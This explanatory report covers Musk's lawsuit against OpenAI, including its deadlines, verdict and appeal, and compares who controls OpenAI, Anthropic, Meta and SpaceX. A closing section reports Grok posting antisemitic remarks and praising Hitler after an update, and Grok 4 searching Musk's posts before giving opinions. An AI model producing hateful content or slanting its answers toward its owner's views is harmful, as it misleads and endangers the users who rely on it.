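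The judge then considered whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust needs property, a charitable purpose and a donor who intended to create it. A gift to a hospital for its general use does not create one, but a gift to support medical research can, even if the hospital already does this research. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would share its technology publicly. OpenAI said he had given the money for its general purposes. The judge thought a jury could believe either side.

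In the same order, the judge explained why the fraud claim was strong enough for a trial. Altman and Brockman assured Musk in late 2017 and early 2018 that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and the judge thought Brockman's private notes from those months could be read as showing an intention to deceive him. The judge did not find that Brockman had lied.

The most awkward evidence against Microsoft was a March 2018 email from its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Altman had sent the company his plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge dismissed two claims against Microsoft but kept the one for aiding a breach of duty. Scott's email helped Musk show that Microsoft might have known of a problem, but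 it also showed that an outsider with the right documents could see as early as 2018 where OpenAI was heading.

### The scope of the trial

The case narrowed further before it reached the jurors. Blockport's *Judge drops fraud claims in Musk's case against OpenAI* reported that the judge dismissed both fraud claims on the Friday before jury selection. That left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jurors still heard a good deal about whether Altman and Brockman had misled Musk, but they had no fraud claim to decide.

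The remaining claims were also ones that judges traditionally decide without a jury. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, this is why the jurors served only as advisers and the judge kept the final decision on both the facts and the law. She also separated liability from remedies, so the court would consider damages and OpenAI's structure only if Musk first showed wrongdoing.

This narrowing helps explain why she excluded evidence about human extinction. The trust claim depended on what conditions came with Musk's gifts and whether OpenAI's leaders had broken them. The enrichment claim depended on what the defendants had gained at his expense. The chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't affect either claim. Musk's best reply would have been that safety was part of OpenAI's purpose, since the founders agreed in 2015 that it should be "a first-class requirement". But the two terms he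 said he had attached to his money were nonprofit status and open source, and a scientist's estimate of the danger would not have helped the jurors decide whether OpenAI had kept to either.

### The verdict and the three cut-off dates

The jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes the verdict form. Question 1 asked whether the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred the charitable trust claim, and Question 3 asked the same about unjust enrichment. The jurors answered yes to both. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped all the other questions, which covered whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a trust or unfairly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped.

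The deadlines followed from two filing dates. Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November. In its report on the verdict, FindLaw gave the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Counting back from each filing gives the dates that news reports mentioned:

| Claim | Filed | Limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
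| Breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding the breach of trust, against Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

Musk had less time to sue for unjust enrichment partly because of how he framed the claim. His lawyers conceded in January that it rested on an implied agreement rather than fraud, so the three-year limit for fraud did not apply.

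Musk made his last payment to OpenAI on 14 September 2020. If the limitation periods had started then, the two years for unjust enrichment would have ended in September 2022 and the three years for the trust claim in September 2023, well before he went to federal court. He therefore needed the discovery rule, under which the period starts only when a plaintiff learns of the wrong or has good reason to suspect it. The trust claim was timely only if he had no good reason to suspect a breach before 5 August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the date was 5 August 2022.

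Most of OpenAI's evidence predated both dates. In pretrial testimony, Musk said he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the terms for a for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Musk didn't reply to either message, but five days after Altman sent the draft, he wrote to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no stake in the for-profit. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, that July. In September 2020, Musk publicly complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

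Musk replied that he had known about a for-profit arm but not what it had become. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its disclosures were "bare bones". In January the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him two important facts: that investors' returns could reach more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in what was left, and that OpenAI had moved its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. In March 2019 Altman had written to Musk that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit", which is hard to reconcile with returns of that size.

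Musk also changed the date on which he said he learned the truth. Before the trial he put it in 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported that at trial he put it in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to make that investment. Either date would mean he filed the trust claim in time. The 2022 date would do the same for the unjust enrichment claim only if he meant the last five months of the year. The change is not damning, since a deal is planned before it is announced, but Musk needed to be precise because his claims depended on when he found out.

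The disagreement was about which act would have broken OpenAI's promise. If it was having a for-profit arm at all, Musk knew in 2019. He has a better case that he learned of the breach later if it was letting the for-profit arm take over nearly everything the charity had built. The jurors did not have to say on the verdict form which act they had in mind, so nobody outside the jury room knows how they reasoned.

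Several reports claimed more than the verdict form supports. FindLaw wrote that the jury concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors gave no such date, and under the discovery rule they could have found only that he should have known. The Next Web counted his delay from his departure in 2018 to his first lawsuit, filed in state court in February 2024. Using that lawsuit's date would have moved the cut-offs back by about five months, but they would still have come after the documents of 2018 to 2020. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) wrote that the jury "cleared" OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching the trust. The headline of Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) described the result better.

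The judge accepted the verdict at once. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". This is consistent with her refusal to end the case in January, because at that stage she had to give Musk the benefit of every reasonable doubt about the evidence, while after the trial she could weigh it herself. Mondaq reported that she formally adopted the verdict in an order of 20 May. She did not decide whether there had been a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it.

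### What Musk asked for

Musk sought damages for OpenAI's nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring. News reports put the damages at from $134 billion to more than $180 billion. Musk lost, so the judge never had to choose a figure or decide who would pay it, and what a win would have meant for investors is partly guesswork.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft owns 27 percent. Other investors and employees own the remaining 47 percent, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. If the company itself had paid $134 billion to the Foundation and its value had fallen by the same amount, the other shareholders would have borne 74 percent of the cost, or about $99 billion, including about $36 billion for Microsoft. The company was valued at $852 billion,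 so the loss would have been heavy but not fatal, assuming the company could have raised the money.

Investors would have kept the same shares if Altman and Brockman had been removed, but they would have lost the managers they had chosen to back. Directors would have had to find replacements while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Removal was the only one of the three remedies aimed at particular people, so it came closest to the question of who should control the technology. But the court would have removed the two men for breaching a trust, not because someone else would be safer.

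Undoing the restructuring would have been the most far-reaching remedy. Microsoft's earlier investments of $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion came with rights to receive up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion respectively, according to the January order. Those caps total $92 billion, although the largest was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in the $852 billion company is worth about $230 billion on paper. The comparison is rough because it compares payments over many years with today's share price, but it suggests that restoring the old structure could have cost Microsoft more than the damages. Returning to a nonprofit with no investors would have raised the harder problem of what to do with the money investors had already put in.

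Much of what investors stood to lose was profit above the earlier caps on their returns. That profit would have gone to the nonprofit if the caps had stayed, and Musk said the nonprofit had already lost it. The remedy would therefore have been unfair to investors only if they had good reason to think the structure was lawful.

### Deadlines, standing and the people who relied on the structure

Investors had some reason to think so. In each of its agreements with Microsoft from 2019 to 2023, OpenAI stated that it was not breaking any obligation to anyone else. People also took jobs for shares in the company, and other firms signed contracts with it. A filing deadline protects them all by limiting how long a dispute among the founders can threaten their deals. It also spares courts from relying on old memories, and much of this trial concerned conversations from nine years earlier.

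Rules on standing limit who can bring such a suit. When California's supreme court widened the right to sue in 1964, it still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. If anyone who disliked OpenAI's direction could sue to reverse it, no investor could rely on its structure. In this case, the rules stopped Musk and Zilis from suing over self-dealing or on OpenAI's behalf. They did not stop the charitable trust claim, so only the deadline for suing protected investors from it.

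Some of those who relied on the structure had reason to doubt it, though. Microsoft's chief technology officer asked in 2018 whether the donors knew, and notes from an October 2020 meeting of its executives include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took to refer to OpenAI. Anyone who invested after February 2024 knew that Musk was suing and presumably considered the risk. The argument from reliance is strongest for employees and for investors who invested between 2019 and early 2024 without seeing what Microsoft saw.

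PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. He objects that deadlines reward a defendant who hides what he is doing. The discovery rule is meant to prevent this, since the clock does not start while a wrong is well hidden. But the rule works best when there is a single secret. When an organisation changes in small steps, each may seem too minor to sue over, and by the time the whole change is plain, the early steps may have given a donor enough reason for suspicion to start the clock.

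A lawsuit in 2019 would have been weak, because the nonprofit still controlled the new company and Musk accepted capped returns if the cap was low enough. But he never asked how high the cap was. He had received the terms before the company existed, he had lawyers and money, and Zilis, who worked for him, was close to OpenAI's leaders throughout. Jurors could reasonably think that someone in his position should have found out what the cap was.

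The verdict is also less of a precedent than Musk claims, because other courts do not have to follow a jury's view of what he knew and when. A small donor who never received a term sheet could still argue that she had no reason to suspect anything. The January ruling on standing may matter more for other charities, because it gives donors in California a detailed argument that they can enforce the conditions on their gifts, even when the money passed through a donor-advised fund. That ruling does not bind other judges either, but they can adopt its reasoning.

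Legal commentators have differed more in emphasis than in their account of what happened. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quoted Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries. She thought that using a jury helped legitimise the outcome, which favours OpenAI because nine citizens and the judge all agreed. The commentary published by the University of Western Australia stressed what the jury and judge had not decided, and called a verdict on a deadline "a statement about timing, not purpose". That describes the law fairly, but it does not show that the jurors were wrong about the deadline, and a deadline serves its purpose only if it can end a case that might have succeeded.

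State attorneys general can also enforce a charitable trust, and those of California and Delaware had reached their own settlement with OpenAI before the trial. Musk's complaint about the deadline would be much stronger if it had let OpenAI escape all public oversight.

### The appeal

On 19 May 2026, the day after the verdict, Musk asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. A party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, and Musk's competition claims were still waiting for a later phase. They have since gone to mediation. Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to enter final judgment on part of a case if there is "no just reason for delay". Musk argued that the charitable claims were separate enough from the competition claims to qualify.

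Mondaq reported that, as of 10 August 2026, the judge had not entered a final judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The deadline for filing a notice normally runs from the final judgment, so the lack of one does not mean that he has given up.

Musk's chances on appeal depend on what he challenges. The judge suggested after the verdict that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known was a question of fact. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong, but it considers questions of law afresh. Musk would therefore do better to argue that the court applied the wrong legal test for when he should have known, for example by treating the creation of a subsidiary as notice of everything that followed.

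The advisory jury makes the outcome of an appeal less predictable. Diamond told Bloomberg Law that such a jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court would have to review the judge's own findings, so the jurors' unanimous verdict would not protect the result as an ordinary jury verdict might. It would matter how fully the judge had explained why she agreed with them.

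A win for Musk on appeal would most likely send the case back to Gonzalez Rogers for the questions the jurors skipped. It would not by itself restructure OpenAI or remove Altman. The skipped questions include two more defences on the verdict form. One is laches, an unreasonable delay that harms the other side, which OpenAI could argue even if Musk had met the statutory deadline. The other is unclean hands, the rule that a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted badly in the same matter. That defence would bring Musk's own attempt to control OpenAI back before the court.

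## Who holds control on paper and who uses it in practice

The verdict of May 2026 left OpenAI's restructuring in place. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that started the company, has the power to choose its directors, and neither Altman nor any investor does. Anthropic divides this power between a trust and its seven founders. Musk holds it at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds it at Meta.

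Formal powers do not always hold in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation it created in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint and replace all of OpenAI Group's directors. The chief executive answers to these directors. Microsoft owns almost a quarter of the company but cannot appoint any of them.

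This arrangement had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set the conditions that OpenAI's safety mission come before the new company's financial interests, that the nonprofit keep control, and that it get a fair deal in money and in access to the technology (Delaware News, 2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate memorandum, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), under which the Foundation keeps sole power to appoint the company's board for as long as it holds special Class N shares. OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in California.

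The most important condition is that OpenAI Group's directors, who usually balance the mission against shareholders' returns, may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety or security. The Foundation can also stop the release of a model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had fought the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the two agreements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and treated the safety rule as the most valuable. It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, though a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. Its grudging approval carries more weight than OpenAI's own claim to have the industry's strongest mission-focused governance. The group's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) took the same view of the safety rule a year later.

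Under the rule, someone still has to decide which questions are about safety. If a rival is about to release a better model, OpenAI's decision whether to release its own sooner is both a commercial decision and a safety decision. Directors who saw it mainly as commercial would go back to balancing.

The two boards also consist of nearly the same people. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reported that all the Foundation's directors would also sit on OpenAI Group's board, to avoid fragmented governance. The Associated Press reported soon afterwards that one of them, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, would attend the company's board only as an observer. Under either account, if the Foundation's directors dismissed the company's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. The Foundation has no shareholders and its directors choose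 their own successors, so formal control of OpenAI rests with eight people, Altman and seven independent directors.

The Foundation's stake has shrunk since October 2025, when it held 26 percent of OpenAI Group and Microsoft, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, held roughly 27 percent. A later listing of shareholders puts them at about 22.5 and 23.3 percent. New share issues could explain the declines even if neither holder sold anything. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that the valuation included the new money. The new investors therefore received 122/852 of the company, or 14.3 percent, and every existing stake shrank to 85.7 percent of its previous size. That would reduce 26 percent to 22.3 and 27 percent to 23.1,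 close to the listed figures. Reports of the trial that spring often still used the October figures. OpenAI raised about $11 billion more in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would have reduced each existing stake by less than a hundredth of its size.

The Foundation's control depends on the Class N shares, not the size of its stake, so it did not shrink when the stake did. The stake still affects how the Foundation might use that control. At a company valuation of $1.25 trillion, 22.5 percent is worth about $280 billion, nearly all of the charity's wealth, so its directors would reduce what they have to give away if they stopped a profitable model.

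### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. A company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of control, each based on a single share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, holds one of these shares, called Class T. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. They now elect four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake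 in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The founders hold the other share, Class F, through a company of their own. It always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not pick. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that new share issues cannot dilute it and that founders keep a say over it even after giving away 98 percent of their shares, which matters because each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported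 that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four who agree can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote, a limit that Musk and Zuckerberg do not face.

The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their economic stake. Their listed holdings total about 1.7 billion shares, worth $141 billion at the offer price of $83. That is 13 percent of the $1.1 trillion value of Anthropic's existing shares, or 9 percent of the $1.5 trillion value including shares the company may still have to issue. The founders can also vote these ordinary shares. If every existing share carried a vote, they would together have about 56 percent of the votes. Their actual percentage is higher because Amazon, Google and other business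 partners hold non-voting shares.

The founders' share can expire, unlike the trust's. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, and Anthropic then cancels the share without paying for it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would afterwards divide into three groups, with one group up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. A buyer trying to take over the company would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

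Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first, which gave special control only to the trust. A later draft added the founders' Class F share, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic had presented the trust as its main safeguard for three years, and it gave the founders special control as well just before the public could buy shares.

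Observers disagree about whether the founders could overrule the trust. On paper the trust looks stronger, because it picks the majority of the board and a board can dismiss a chief executive. The trustees cannot do so themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, but they could elect four directors who would. Critics have long suspected that the trust lacks this power in practice. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, said that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders can still overrule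 the trust if the employees side with them. Class E shares fit that reading, because they give employees votes on a few matters and disappear together with the founders' share.

If he is right, the trust checks the founders only while they lack the staff's support. It would be a weak check if the founders and employees all wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and the careers of the four trustees support this view.

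### Ten votes a share at Meta and SpaceX

Musk and Zuckerberg rely on a more common device, shares that carry extra votes. Suppose someone owns a fraction e of a company in shares with k votes each, and everyone else has one vote a share. For every share in the company, he casts ke votes and the others cast 1 − e. His part of the total is therefore

ke / (ke + 1 − e).

Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction e of a company and his shares carry k votes each, while all other shares carry one. He has a majority of the votes when ke > 1 − e, or e > 1/(k + 1). He therefore needs more than half the shares if his carry one vote each, but just over one eleventh, or about 9.1 percent, if they carry ten.

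Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, nearly all of it in shares with ten votes each. For every 100 Meta shares, his 13 carry about 130 votes and the other 87 carry one vote each, which gives him about 60 percent of the total. Meta's recent proxy statements (documents sent to shareholders before a vote) list a slightly higher figure. He could sell almost a third of his shares and keep a majority of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, also through shares with extra votes.

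Meta is now further loosening the link between Zuckerberg's votes and his wealth. On 21 October 2026 it announced that every shareholder would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share held. Legal 500 reported that the new shares would arrive in January. If Zuckerberg then sold all of his Class C shares, his stake would fall from 13 percent to 6.5 percent, but he would keep 60 percent of the votes. If he instead sold half of his present shares, and they lost their extra votes on sale, he would have 41 percent of the votes. A shareholder sued within a week of the announcement. Meta, then called Facebook, tried the same thing in 2016 and dropped the plan the following year, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify in a similar suit.

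Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) noted that SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026, soon after xAI had merged with the social network X. According to the May prospectus, as reported in investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026), Musk held 12.3 percent of the Class A shares, which have one vote each, and 93.6 percent of the Class B shares, which have ten. Together with his 85.1 percent of the votes, these figures imply that Class B makes up about 46 percent of all shares and that Musk owned about half of the company. He would have 91 percent of the votes if his half were all Class B and everyone else's shares were Class A, but some of his shares are Class A and a few other insiders own Class B.

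SpaceX sold shares worth $85.7 billion in June, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. If those were all new Class A shares, they reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than a percentage point, to about 84 percent. To reduce his share to half, SpaceX would have to issue more than three and a half times as many new Class A shares as it had in total before the listing.

Even that would not remove him, because SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, gives Class B shareholders the right to elect a majority of the board. Before the listing, the managers of several public pension funds objected in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), to a provision that lets only Class B shareholders dismiss Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. They argued that "as a mathematical matter" he must therefore vote against himself to lose his job. They used an earlier estimate that he held 79 percent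 of the votes on 42 percent of the shares, but their argument does not depend on either number.

| Company | Who chooses most directors | That holder's economic stake | Who could take the power away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | OpenAI Foundation (all directors) | About 22.5% | No shareholder; the two attorneys general can go to court |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven) | None | Perhaps the founders and employees together |
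| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Musk | About half before the listing | Musk, as holder of 93.6% of Class B |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 13% | Zuckerberg, by selling enough shares |

### What shareholders agree to

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", however they vote. Investors still bought about 980 million shares at $83, more than the 825 million the company had planned to sell at $70 to $78. A lawyer writing for Legal 500 advises founders to settle control before selling any shares to the public and to disclose it on the cover: "The price will reflect it, and that is the bargain." On this view, shareholders have no grievance about the founders' power because they accepted it when they bought.

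Investors have accepted the bargain more and more often. Lichtenberg cited figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founders' control makes companies more valuable, because founders can demand extra votes when their business is obviously promising, so the companies that grant them may already be the strongest.

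Consent is also weaker for people who own shares through a fund. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the stock, and the people whose pensions are in those funds never see the prospectus. They could choose another fund, but most would not know they had a reason to. Investors can also consent only to risks to their own money. Anthropic lists catastrophic harm from AI among the risks of its business, and people who hold no shares have not agreed to that risk.

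Shareholders keep some rights regardless of the voting rules. Directors owe the company loyalty and reasonable care. A controlling shareholder may generally vote as he likes, but he may not use control to enrich himself at the others' expense. If he sells the company an asset or negotiates his own pay, a court can review whether the terms were fair. Delaware made such suits harder in 2025, and many deals are now protected from them if an independent committee or the other shareholders approve.

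Founders take a greater risk when they change the terms of control after selling shares to the public. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare tried to secure their control seven years after its listing and ended up in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. A Legal 500 article predicts that Meta will fare better with its Class C shares because Zuckerberg's control was in its charter from the start.

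Musk has reason to dislike that court. In 2024 one of its judges cancelled his Tesla pay award, finding that he had controlled the company during the pay negotiations through his hold over the directors, though he had only about 22 percent of the votes. Delaware's supreme court restored his pay in December 2025, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy. SpaceX left Delaware within weeks of the first ruling, and its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation. Wang, who saw parts of SpaceX's filing in April 2026, reported that the company would also push shareholders' disputes into private arbitration and restrict where they could bring claims. Musk's shareholders at SpaceX, who have few votes, therefore have less access to a public court than Zuckerberg's.

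### Who can enforce a public purpose

SpaceX has no public benefit purpose to enforce. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a public purpose, but Delaware law lets very few people sue the directors for neglecting it. Under the state's General Corporation Law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe members of the public no duty based on the public's interest in that benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the benefit against other interests, and they need at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

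For companies this large, those thresholds are very far apart. At OpenAI's November valuation, 2 percent is worth $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft have that much, but an employee who thought the company was neglecting safety would not. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Because Anthropic went public, thousands of investors and probably many employees can now ask a court to enforce its mission, a change that commentators have mostly overlooked. But the legal test is lenient toward directors. If they were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, they lose only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have made it.

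Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, and gives this as the reason for adding the trust. The trustees can replace a director without proving anything in court. But nobody outside the company can compel them to act, and Anthropic never made promises to a state official like those OpenAI made to Jennings and Bonta.

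OpenAI is the only one of the four with a public enforcer. The attorneys general oversee the Foundation because it is still a charity, and they can also hold OpenAI to the written agreements. Their power is limited in practice because they depend on what the company discloses and may leave office at the next election. Full disclosure will have to wait, because OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential and Altman has said the company will not go public before 2027.

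### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive and said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Four of the six board members, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to remove him. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who lost his place as chairman and resigned that day. Nobody seriously questioned the board's right to dismiss him. The nonprofit controlled the business, its directors owed their duty to the mission, and OpenAI had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

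Investors, Microsoft and the employees had no formal power over the board, but they could put pressure on it. Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return while the board looked for a successor. On Sunday night it named Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. By late Tuesday the two sides had agreed that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only one of the four to keep his seat.

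The staff's threat worked because it was believable. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so the employees could have continued much the same work there. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but with few researchers and no obvious way to pay for its computing. The staff also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale could hardly have gone ahead if the company had collapsed.

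According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If they believed that, they could have held out, but they were not willing to. Sutskever's fear of a collapse, which he described at the 2026 trial, helps explain why. Nobody had given the staff or Microsoft a vote on who ran OpenAI, but in practice they could together veto the board's decision.

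The board's formal power still mattered. Altman came back without his seat on the board and agreed to an investigation. WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted it, reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though his conduct had not required them to remove him. He then regained his seat. The old directors had also handled the dismissal badly. They told staff almost none of the reasons they later gave in testimony, and employees who heard nothing about dishonesty or resistance to oversight had little reason to support them. The directors might have won if they had explained themselves, had a successor ready and warned Microsoft in advance.

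In a similar confrontation today, the Foundation would have clearer powers than the old board did, and a state official could ask why a dismissal had failed. But OpenAI is now worth about fourteen times as much, so its staff and investors would lose far more from a collapse. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It needs growing sales to pay for that, so a board that held back a major model would soon face pressure from suppliers and lenders. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion and provide much of the computing. They have no votes in Anthropic, just as Microsoft had none on OpenAI's board in 2023, but they may not need votes to influence the company.

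### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X, often in public. Like other chatbots, it works from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company supplies before each conversation. Engineers can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model, so anyone with permission to edit them can alter what millions of people read. Several such changes went wrong in 2025, and they give some idea of how much control Musk exercised over xAI's product and how much he had left to others.

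In February users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this and said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. xAI withdrew the instruction. The change favoured Musk, but no public evidence shows that he asked for it.

On 14 May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name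 the person. Many people suspected Musk, who had often posted about violence against white South Africans, but his posts do not show who made the change. xAI's explanation was also unflattering, because it meant that one employee could change the political content of a widely used chatbot for several hours, three months after the same thing had happened.

xAI had just added a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated when, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. This time it blamed an update to the code around the model rather than a rogue employee. It said the update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people, so Grok had copied extremist users. Musk said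 that Grok had been too eager to please. Responsibility lay with xAI as a company, since its own engineers had released the update. Its account of the cause is plausible, but it rests on xAI's own investigation.

That same week xAI released a new model, Grok 4, and users noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some questions. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, tested this by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its log showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Reporters at TechCrunch saw similar searches when they asked about immigration and abortion. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do this. He guessed that Grok treated Musk's opinion as the relevant one because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same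 explanation on 15 July and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

The searches are better evidence than Grok's explanations of its behavior, because they record what the software did. If the explanation is right, nobody ordered Grok to consult Musk, but his control of the company still influenced its answers through the model's training, without a decision that a board or regulator could have reviewed.

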